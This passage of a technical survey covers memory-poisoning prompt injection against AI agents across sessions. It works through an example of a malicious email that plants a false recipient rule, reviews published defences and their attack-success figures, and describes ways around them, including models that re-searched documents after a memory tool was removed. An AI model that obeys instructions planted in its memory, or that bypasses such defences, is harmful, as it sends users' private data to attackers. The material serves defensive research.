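*Always-On Agents* gives the example of a months-old summary that overrides new evidence only because the memory search ranks it higher. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such memory as "silently authoritative", because the agent stores a passing exchange and later treats it as established knowledge.

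### The budget errand over two runs

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise this month's budget emails and save a note for next time. Mallory's email, which looks like it came from the finance department, gives a false rule that budget notices also go to her address. The agent writes the summary and saves it as a note that includes the false rule. It sends Mallory nothing, so the first run does what the user asked. A month later, the user asks the agent to send the new budgets to the usual people. The agent reads its note, finds two recipients, including Mallory, and emails the budgets to both.

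Mallory doesn't need to send another email, even if the user has deleted the first one. Any of the four approaches can fail here.

A fixed plan fails if the planner reads the note before it plans. It has a good reason to do so, because the request doesn't name the recipients. If m is the saved memory, the plan now comes from

(s₁ … sₙ) ← M(q, m)

and m contains Mallory's rule. The planner writes her address into the program, which the interpreter then runs faithfully. In a system like CaMeL, the address would pass a check on its origin because the planner wrote it.

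Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that saved memories bypass defences built for tool results because they enter a later session through the system prompt, which models tend to trust. They state that the dual LLM pattern, privilege control, control-flow isolation and information-flow control all leave this gap open, but they did not test existing systems of these kinds. A planner could avoid the problem by fetching each memory with a tool and handling it without reading it, as it would an email.

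Label tracking fails if the note loses its label between runs. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES keeps its labels only until a planner run ends. The next run has to label the note again, and can easily label it as trusted because it comes from the agent's own memory.

f-secure does better. When a run ends, it moves the results into main memory together with their labels, as Wu and colleagues describe. The note would stay untrusted, and the second run's planner would receive only a reference to it. But this protects only what stays in that memory. If a tool saves the note as an ordinary file, a later run may label the file by the tool that reads it, and f-secure's default settings trust information from the system's own tools.

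A written policy fails if a model drafts it from the note. Progent's first policy is drafted from the user's request and the tool descriptions, neither of which identifies "the usual people", so a developer might let the drafting model read the agent's memory too. The first policy would then allow emails to Mallory without anyone's approval, because Progent requires approval only when a policy expands. If the drafting model can't read the memory and the first policy allows no email, adding the recipients later expands the policy and requires approval. The approver would at least see Mallory's address, although it would seem to come from the agent's own records.

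Separate compartments fail if they share storage. The email application's model might save the note in a folder that an accounting application's model reads the following month. The two models never exchange a message, so a hub like IsolateGPT's would have no message to show the user.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who designed run-level defences, warn that once an agent has read untrusted data, its output should not be able to manipulate the future behaviour of agents. Their guiding rule against harmful side effects would cover the note if the developer counted saving it as potentially harmful. Developers can easily overlook this, because saving a note looks harmless and is often what the user wants.

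### The missing condition

The noninterference property that Wu and colleagues claim for f-secure protects the trace of a run from untrusted information, but it does not restrict what the run leaves behind. Let Q₁ and Q₂ again be two versions of the agent's information, T(Q) the trusted part of Q, and Q′ the information that exists when the run ends. In its simplest form, the missing condition is

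if T(Q₁) = T(Q₂), then T(Q₁′) = T(Q₂′)

A language model may choose different steps on different occasions, so the full condition has to compare probabilities. For every request q, trace π and possible trusted content r,

Pr[π and T(Q₁′) = r | q, Q₁] = Pr[π and T(Q₂′) = r | q, Q₂]

Adding up both sides over all values of r gives the original one-run property, so the new condition includes the old one.

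With this condition, the guarantee extends to any number of runs. It compares two cases in which the user makes the same requests and the same trusted information arrives between runs, but Mallory may change the untrusted information however and whenever she likes. The claim is that any given sequence of traces has the same probability in both cases.

For one run, this follows directly from the condition. Now assume that after n runs, every combination of traces and remaining trusted content r is equally likely in both cases. The next run starts from states that share the content r and differ only in untrusted information. By the condition, the probability of the next trace and of the trusted content r′ that it leaves depends only on r and the request. Call this probability K(πₙ₊₁, r′ | r). Then

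Pr[π₁ … πₙ₊₁, r′] = Σ Pr[π₁ … πₙ, r] × K(πₙ₊₁, r′ | r), summed over all r

Neither factor depends on what Mallory wrote, so the claim also holds for n + 1 runs, and by induction for any number.

The induction breaks if saving data makes it trusted. Take two mailboxes that are identical except for Mallory's email, which contains the false rule in one and a lunch invitation in the other. The first run makes the same tool calls with either mailbox, so it satisfies the one-run property, but the notes it saves differ. If the notes stay untrusted, the trusted content still matches and the guarantee covers the second run. If saving makes them trusted, the second run's two possible starting states differ in trusted content, and the one-run theorem doesn't cover such pairs. Mallory then chooses a recipient in the second run, even though the theorem holds for every run.

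To meet the condition, the software must keep the label on copied text and also track the decisions that led to each write. Suppose a program asks a quarantined model whether any budget exceeds $1,000 and, if the answer is true, saves the sentence "A budget is over the limit". The sentence contains no untrusted text, but Mallory can control whether it enters memory by influencing the true-or-false answer. CaMeL's strict mode is intended to track such decisions for actions within a run.

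If each run saves a one-bit answer as trusted and Mallory controls every answer, then after ten runs she could have set the memory to any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different states. She still can't write her own instructions, but she has more influence over the eleventh run than the limit for a single run would suggest.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published parallel to this argument. It proves a result about two executions of any length that start from the same trusted state, with the same typed requests and random choices, but possibly different untrusted information. If the system shows the user the same text and receives the same decision at every confirmation, the protected model performs the same operations, makes the same tool calls and gives the same replies in both executions. Untrusted data becomes trusted only when someone confirms the exact value, so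 Mallory's rule could still get through, but only after somebody had seen and accepted it. Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user part of the proof in Lean.

Both arguments assume that the user types the same requests in the two cases. But a user who reads a false figure in a summary may repeat it in next month's request. The software will then treat the figure as the user's own words, and no label on the agent's memory can prevent this.

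### Secrets that move between runs

A similar condition applies to confidentiality, and an agent can violate it without an attacker. In *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a legal research agent that learns the identity of a sealed witness while helping an attorney on Monday. On Friday, it reveals the identity to an attorney on a different case. The agent had permission to use the information on Monday, and nothing in Friday's conversation marks it as secret. In another example, an agent picks up administrator credentials during a debugging session and later puts them into production code. Each session can satisfy its own policy even though the sessions together leak the credentials.

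*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a test case with the same structure. The agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and uses the saved note in an operations report on the fourth. If the second session has no record that the note was confidential, a rule against putting secrets in reports won't stop the agent from using it there.

Siu and colleagues point out that benchmarks that reset the agent's context between tasks can't detect such violations. The first budget run would pass such a test because the agent completes the user's task and sends nothing to the attacker.

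### How long planted text can survive

Das and colleagues measured an attack of this type on a simulated email assistant. The assistant reads one malicious email and saves part of it. In a later session, the user mentions something sensitive, such as their income or health, and the saved text leads the assistant to email those details to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if the email contains all the personal information from the user's message.

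They tested four kinds of memory and an assistant with no memory. The attacker knew how the assistant worked but could influence it only through the email. An automated search rewrote the email up to 40 times in response to feedback, and the researchers then tested the best version on new cases. The table shows the results after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence:

| Memory | Attack success, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5-mini |
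|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| A list that the assistant edits | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that another model extracts | 80% | 85% |
| A searchable store of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| The most recent conversation history | 100% | 60% |

The attack did not fade over the 100 sessions, so ending a run may not clear an injection, even if many ordinary runs follow. The individual figures are less certain, because each averages only 60 runs and the order of the harmless sessions strongly affected the results. When Das and colleagues shuffled those sessions 20 times, the success rate for recent conversation history reached 100% in 14 of the orderings and was much lower in the others.

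### Storing an instruction and acting on it

The success rate in such a test measures how often the agent both saves the instruction and later obeys it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured these two steps separately. Each test had four sessions with no shared conversation history. In the first, the user asked the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them. One document in the company's collection contained a false rule that outgoing emails must also go to an outside address. Two harmless sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its saved policies and draft a project update.

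Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models, with 5,040 runs including controls. The models saved the false rule in every attack run, so this part of the study measured only whether the defences stopped them from acting on it. For two of the models, important results did not reproduce later. For the other seven, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| Two filters on the user's message | 100% with either |
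| Two filters on retrieved documents | 100% with either |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 100% |
| Removal of the tool that reads saved memories | 0% |

The filters on the user's message never checked the false rule, because it arrived in a document. The document filters, which used a small classifier and a small language model, checked it but did not flag it as malicious. In a separate test, three larger models flagged the document every time and raised no false alarms, although the test included only one malicious document.

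Removing the memory tool worked because the agent could no longer read the saved rule, but this defence failed with some other models in a further test. A Mistral model searched the company's documents again, found the original rule and obeyed it in 39 of 40 runs. Models from Z.AI and OpenAI got around the restriction in 13 and 22 of 40 runs, respectively. A defence that covers memory therefore also has to cover any other source where the agent can find the same text.

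Labelling the memory as untrusted did not help when only the model read the label. Leong added a warning to the saved text that nobody had validated it, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 each still sent the email in all 50 runs. An explicit instruction not to follow email rules from memory prevented the email in every GPT-5.1 run but in none of the GPT-4.1-mini runs. f-secure avoids this problem because software, rather than the model, acts on the label.

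Leong also tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with no defence in place. The current version of the paper replaces earlier results, because a bug in those tests had discarded the saved rule. In the corrected tests, from October 2026, seven models sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so less often. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the rule as an instruction. Several saved either nothing or a security warning, and a content filter ended the sessions with Opus 5 before it had saved or rejected the rule.

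An instruction saved in memory can be harmless until a later task gives the agent a reason to use it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in memory in most of those runs. But the user had asked only for a draft and had provided no project news, and these models sent almost no emails to anyone. When Leong supplied the news and asked the agent to send the update, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6.

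The wording of the saved note also seemed to matter. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs in which the memory contained a plain instruction. It failed in all 23 other runs, where the memory contained a warning, a request to verify the rule or no record of the address. This is only a correlation, because the models chose the wording themselves.

Deleting one saved entry later could leave the attacker's address in memory, because four of the nine open-weight models stored the malicious content under more than one name in nearly every undefended run. The attack is also hard to detect from the order of tool calls, because an agent sending a legitimate email based on memory also reads a note and then sends a message. In related work by Leong, detectors based on call order wrongly flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of legitimate cases, depending on the model.

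None of the six defences fixes a plan, tracks labels or separates applications, so the study does not measure how well those approaches protect a second run. The storage rates may also be unusually high because the user asked the agent to save the rules and the collection contained only three documents. Leong worked alone, used simulated tools and reports no independent replication. Measuring the two events separately is still useful, because a test that checks only for a harmful email can miss an instruction already in memory.

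### False memories in four agent frameworks

A false memory can also corrupt an agent's answers without leading to a forbidden tool call. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), using the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

In one experiment, the researchers put false claims into the current conversation. In another, they put 72 false records into a long-term store with 84 genuine ones, and each framework answered 228 questions, three times over. An attack succeeded when the answer repeated the false claim:

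| Framework | Attack success, same conversation | Attack success, long-term store | Accuracy on clean questions, long-term store |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 78.0% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

Having a model review the draft answer did not reliably help. LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw each included this step, but two of them repeated false claims from the conversation more often than LangChain, which had no such step. The reviewer could have caught the claim only if it had some reason to treat the conversation or the record as unreliable.

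All four frameworks used the same search system for the long-term store, and it retrieved false records at the same rate in each, 82.3%. The agents repeated the false claims less often than they retrieved them. But their low accuracy on clean questions suggests that they also had trouble using genuine records. OpenClaw repeated the fewest false claims and gave the fewest correct answers.

The two experiments used different material and different thresholds for deciding whether an answer matched the false claim, so the lower attack success with the long-term store does not show that lasting memory is safer than conversation history. Scoring in the long-term test also seems imprecise, with a reported false poison rate of 17.6% to 25.0%. Lazer and colleagues measured only how often answers repeated the false claims, not how often an agent would have sent an email or made a payment because of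 them.

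## Carrying the limits from one run to the next

An agent that forgot everything after each run would never act on Mallory's false rule about budget notices, but it also couldn't send the notices to "the usual people". A developer can try to prevent the attack by clearing what a run leaves behind, checking content when the agent saves or recalls it, or keeping labels attached to stored data. Each remedy is safe across runs only if it keeps untrusted data from affecting what later runs treat as trusted.

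### Clearing the state

*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) describes a design that discards most of what an agent learns in a run. Each pass through a business process, such as reviewing one job application, is a separate run with its own identifier. When the run finishes or fails, software resets every agent to the last sound version of its long-term memory, and the next run starts from that version.

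A complete reset meets the condition because it leaves the trusted information as it was before the run, whatever Mallory wrote. ElBendary assumes that the reset works, but a temporary file or shared folder that it missed could still carry her text into a later run. A reset also can't undo effects outside the agent, such as a calendar entry, so the software has to label these again when a later run reads them.

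The main drawback is that the agent loses useful memory. In a scripted test in *MemLineage*, one configuration withheld all stored memories from the agent. It stopped all three types of memory attack but failed all four legitimate tasks, because each needed something from memory.

ElBendary therefore lets an agent keep its plans. After a run, the agent writes down the steps it followed, and a separate verifier compares them with the logs. If they match, the plan goes into long-term memory; otherwise, the software discards it. This could let the budget agent keep a general procedure for sending notices without keeping the note that contains Mallory's rule.

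This check also assumes that no agent can alter the logs. Otherwise, an attacker could edit a log to match a false plan. Even with accurate logs, a match shows only that the agent did what it reports. If Mallory had tricked the agent into copying her on a notice, a plan with that step would match the log and could enter long-term memory. ElBendary acknowledges that the check relies on other parts of the architecture to stop the harmful action first, and supports the design with reasoned arguments rather than formal proofs.

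### Checking what the agent saves

The agent can keep far more if software inspects each change to its files. In *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) developed such a check for agents that work in a folder of notes, settings and skills, which they reread in later sessions. In one of their examples, a project note says that release reports need a short diagnostic block, and a settings file later defines that block as text copied from the user's private notes. Neither file looks like an attack on its own, but together they cause the agent to copy private text into a shared document when the user asks for a release report.

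Their system, DASGuard, first applies each proposed edit to a spare copy of the file and scans the passages that changed. It gives a passage s the score

D(s) = max{R(s), E(s), M(s)}

where R measures whether the passage matches a written rule, E how close its meaning is to known examples of instructions, and M whether it matches something DASGuard flagged earlier. One strong signal is enough to trigger a closer look. DASGuard then works out where the passage came from, where the agent is trying to put it, what it would do there, and whether the user authorised it.

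DASGuard blocks unauthorised instructions that would change protected files or cause an outside action. In less serious cases, it removes the instruction, quotes it as data or marks it as unverified, then saves the cleaned copy. For the budget note, it should detect that a line from an email is about to become a standing rule about recipients, although the user asked only for a summary.

Tan and colleagues tested DASGuard on ClawTrojan, their own benchmark of 339 attacks and 23 harmless or borderline cases, most of which unfold over several steps. The agent used GPT-5.4:

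| Defence | Attack steps that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded at every step | False alarms on harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL, adapted to this setting | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |

The 95.5% figure is high partly because the researchers tried each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired those that failed before including them in the benchmark. The gap between the defences is more informative, although the CaMeL row is for an adaptation, not the original system. The false alarm rate comes from only 92 harmless steps, about 12 of which DASGuard wrongly flagged.

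The success rates also leave out cases in which DASGuard stopped the main harm but unsafe content remained. That is a reasonable way to score a single run, but the agent will read the remaining content in the next run.

DASGuard depends much more on knowing where text came from than on recognising suspicious wording. When Tan and colleagues removed its source labels, 92.7% of attack steps succeeded, almost as many as with no defence. Removing its record of earlier findings raised the rate only to 20.1%. The labels can be wrong, however, because DASGuard labels text already in the workspace as clean unless it overlaps with an earlier finding. An instruction that the scan misses once will therefore be labelled clean the next time the agent reads it, so an attacker who knew this would need only one miss. Tan and colleagues leave tests against such adaptive attackers to future work.

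Checking memories when the agent recalls them runs into a similar problem. *MemLineage* points out that a filter that reads only the text can't distinguish an honest summary from one that contains an attacker's claim. "Finance also receives the budget notices" looks the same whether it came from the finance department or from Mallory, so the software needs a record of the note's origins.

### Tracking influence by meaning

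*Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, which saves such a record with the data. When an agent stores an item, NeuroTaint saves the item's source labels beside it and restores them when a later session retrieves the item. Because the agent may have rewritten the text several times by then, NeuroTaint waits until the agent makes a consequential tool call, then looks for signs that a labelled source influenced the call.

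It has four ways to find content from the source in the call's arguments, and tries the cheapest first. It looks for a unique marker that it attached to the source when the agent first read it. It then measures how many characters the two texts share in the same order:

overlap = length of longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text

If the agent has reworded the source, NeuroTaint compares the meanings of the two texts, using numerical representations from a small language model. Finally, it repeats this comparison with short sections of the source, in case the attacker hid one paragraph in a long web page. If Mallory's rule led the agent to email her, her address would appear in both the original email and the recipient field, so the overlap measure could detect the link.

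A source can also influence a decision without any of its text appearing in the call. For example, a false policy might make the agent forward an ordinary customer message. If the four text checks find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the suspected source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If not, the source probably influenced the decision.

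This test removes one source at a time, so it could miss duplicates. If two notes contain the same false policy, removing either one leaves the other, and the model may answer both times that the agent would have made the call anyway. Duplicates are a realistic problem, since several models in Leong's storage-versus-action study saved the malicious rule under more than one name. The model that answers the question also reads the attacker's text and might follow instructions in it.

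NeuroTaint presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source influences a consequential call. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 (the share of its warnings that were correct) and a recall of 0.935 (the share of real influences it found), which means it missed about 13 influences and raised about 16 false alarms. The average audit took 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question to the language model used 457 tokens.

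NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which combines precision and recall. These scores give little evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence. The comparison counted any path from an untrusted source to a consequential tool as a warning, and FIDES was designed to block such paths, not to explain afterwards which ones mattered.

NeuroTaint analyses logs after the fact. It could show the user that the budgets went to Mallory because of an email the agent read a month earlier, but it would not have prevented this. Missing 6.5% of influences is tolerable in an audit, which can still reveal most problems. If a system that blocked calls missed as many, an attacker could keep trying until one attempt got through.

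### Signed ancestry

*MemLineage* also objects that nothing protects NeuroTaint's labels. An attacker who can write to the memory store could change a label from untrusted to trusted. The web-based attacker in NeuroTaint's threat model can't write to the store, so this doesn't contradict NeuroTaint's results. The objection matters more when the memory is an ordinary file that a hijacked agent can edit.

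MemLineage prevents this by signing each memory entry together with its label. The signature is a value computed with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the entry. Software checks the signature every time the agent recalls the entry and drops the entry if the check fails. A separate log makes additions and deletions hard to hide. Neither the signature nor the log can detect a label that was already wrong when the software signed it.

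Each entry also lists its *parents*, the earlier entries that the model had in front of it when it wrote the new one. Every parent p of an entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted information to 3 for material from outside, and a new entry takes the worst level among its influential parents:

level(c) = max level(p), taken over parents with w(p, c) > τ

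The developer chooses the threshold τ. The rule resembles f-secure's join, except that it ignores parents with little influence. Before a consequential call, a gate checks the ancestry of the memories that led to the call. The agent could still tell the user what the budget note contains, but it couldn't use Mallory's address as a recipient.

*MemLineage* proves that an untrusted label reaches the end of any chain in which every weight exceeds τ. The difficulty is getting the weights right. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which keeps every label but marks many entries as untrusted unnecessarily. Another method asks a language model to estimate the influence. Suppose its estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each new summary:

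0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With τ = 0.3, the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. By default, MemLineage treats an entry with no influential parent as trusted, so the fifth summary would be as trusted as the user's own words.

Signatures alone stopped one of the three scripted attacks on memory. They failed against the other two because the agent had signed the malicious entries. MemLineage stopped all three. In a small test with live models, an agent using GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

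Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight takes about 0.7. If a model estimates the weights, each write also needs a model call. Attackers who know the design are a bigger concern than computing time. Three evasions worked under the default settings: getting the agent to save an entry without listing the untrusted parent, pushing that parent's weight below the threshold, and using a long chain of summaries.

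Stricter settings stopped all three evasions, but one setting also blocked a legitimate task. It refused any consequential action based on an entry without parents, including an email the user had directly asked the agent to remember to send. These were single scripted cases, so they show that the evasions are possible but not how often they would work.

### How much one label should cover

A system that keeps labels also has to decide how much data each label covers. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that labels each memory item separately. In one example, a team of agents reviews and releases software. A malicious comment on a code change ends up in one agent's summary, which goes into memory. Another agent later retrieves the summary as trusted and releases malicious code. Labelling each item separately would keep the summary marked as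 untrusted without marking the rest of the memory.

The alternative is one label for a whole session or memory store. This misses no influence as long as the original sources have correct labels, because everything becomes untrusted once any part of it is. But it soon becomes useless. Suppose an agent merges everything it learns into one memory, and each run independently has a 20% chance of reading untrusted data. The probability that the memory is still trusted after ten runs is

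0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

On average, the first untrusted data arrives in the fifth run. From then on, every run that loads the memory is untrusted from the start, even if it reads only emails from colleagues.

If each of the ten runs saved a separate item instead, about eight items would still be trusted. That assumes each item depends only on what its own run read from outside, but agents usually also build on items saved by earlier runs. Suppose a fifth of the stored items are untrusted, and a run retrieves five at random before writing a new one. Under a cautious rule, the new item is trusted only if all five are trusted and the run reads nothing untrusted from outside. The probability of that is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so taint can spread through separate items too.

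The software can slow this spread by ignoring items that seem to have had no influence, as MemLineage does with its threshold, but it will sometimes miss a real influence. If it correctly detects 95% of influences at each step, and the errors are independent, an untrusted label survives ten successive summaries with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Users will notice when too much taint blocks their work, but a missed influence is harder to spot because the agent carries on as normal with Mallory's text among its trusted memories.

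*MemLineage* compares coarse and fine labels on 13 scripted actions, such as bank transfers and emails, that mix trusted and untrusted information. A gate that blocked every action with untrusted text in the context completed none of them. A finer gate checked where each argument came from and tried to replace any that an attacker had supplied with a trusted value, such as the account number on a genuine bill. It completed nine actions and kept the attacker's values out of all 13. The researchers designed these cases to show the weakness of coarse labels, so the results do not estimate the completion rate in everyday use. In a related trial on AgentDojo, the benchmark's correct answers stood in for the trusted records, which a real deployment would have to get from a source it could rely on.

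A developer can partly avoid the problem by using the map-reduce pattern again, with a separate quarantined model handling each budget email and saving its own item. Mallory's email then taints only one saved item. If one model read all the emails and wrote a single note, no later label could reliably separate her influence from the rest.

### Labels lost between components

A stored label protects nothing if another component drops it. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to a merchant whose account appears only as an alias. After a policy check approves the payment, an adapter converts the request into the bank's format and replaces the alias with an account number. If the adapter is faulty or compromised, it can insert the attacker's account and sign the result, which then has a genuine signature and is a type of payment the policy allows.

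They also prove a simple result about missing information. Let D be a decision that depends on a label, and let q be a step that removes the label. Then there are two records, E and E′, for which

q(E) = q(E′) but D(E) ≠ D(E′)

As in the argument for Conflux, anything that sees only the output of q must treat both records the same way. The second budget run sees only that output if it loads the note from an ordinary file.

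Under their system, also called Continuity, each component must pass on security information unchanged or provide signed evidence for any change. For the payment, the adapter would need a statement from a trusted directory that the alias belongs to that account. Software checks the whole chain before issuing a permit for the action. Just before the action happens, it checks that the permit is still valid and matches the action exactly.

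Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each, or 2,560 attacks in total. Continuity stopped all of them, while the best of the incomplete combinations they tried let 65.6% through. It also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a further decision. The typical delay was about 7 milliseconds. The tests used no language model, and the researchers wrote both the faults and the system that stops them. The results therefore show that the code enforces its rules. Zheng and Yang say they don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The protection fails if an agent can reach the bank by any route that skips the final check.

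### Who may endorse a stored item

Some untrusted memories are correct and useful, so an agent needs a way to promote them. The agent that wrote a memory is a poor judge of it, because the same injection may have influenced both the memory and the judgement. Software also shouldn't treat a signature as an endorsement. In one test in *MemLineage*, the agent saved a summary of an outside document under the user's name. The signature was valid, but it didn't show that the user had agreed with the summary.

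The user is the obvious person to ask about their own preferences, such as who "the usual people" are. But they may not know whether the finance department has really changed its rules, and Mallory designed the email to suggest that it had. Someone responsible for the budgets would be a better person to ask about that. An endorser should have authority over whatever the memory will be used for, which follows the idea behind Conflux that text should not lead to an action its author had no right to take.

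Marking the whole note as trusted would also endorse anything else Mallory had put in it. Continuity treats data from memory as untrusted by default, like data from a web page, and offers a narrower form of endorsement that Zheng and Yang call a typed release. A release allows one exact value from one source to fill one field, for a particular task and tool, until the release expires. For example, it might allow the amount on an invoice to fill the amount field of a payment if the amount is between 1 and 20,000 cents. If someone later changes the amount, the release no longer applies, even if the new amount is within the range.

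A release for the budget notices could allow one address in the recipient field. It covers a single task, so somebody would have to issue another next month. A longer-lasting release would reduce approval fatigue by requiring fewer requests, but the agent might keep using an address after its owner had left the company.

### Deleting a source and what came from it

Suppose the user discovers that Mallory's email was malicious and deletes it. The note based on the email is still in memory, and so is anything the agent has since written using the note. A system without ancestry records cannot reliably find these items, because the agent may have reworded them.

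Deletion can even make matters worse, because if software removed the email from the ancestry records and recalculated the labels, the note might have no influential parent left and would then become trusted under MemLineage's default rule. MemLineage instead keeps the original record in its log and adds a signed marker recording the deletion. The log contains only a hash, a short code computed from the entry's identifier and signature, so in principle a developer could erase the email's text and still know that the note descends from it.

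What to do with the marked note is a separate decision. Deleting everything derived from the email is the safest choice, but it would also remove the genuine budgets from the summary. Keeping the note with an untrusted label leaves the figures available for reading but not for consequential actions. The agent could also rewrite the note from the remaining emails, much as Siddiqui and colleagues' system regenerates an answer from trusted documents alone. This takes a model call for each affected item, and the agent has to start with the oldest, since later items may depend on it. The original emails must also still be available.

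Some information from the email may be stored outside the agent's memory. If the agent has saved Mallory's address in a shared contact list or a colleague's calendar, other agents may already have copied it without recording where it came from. Somebody would have to correct those records by hand.
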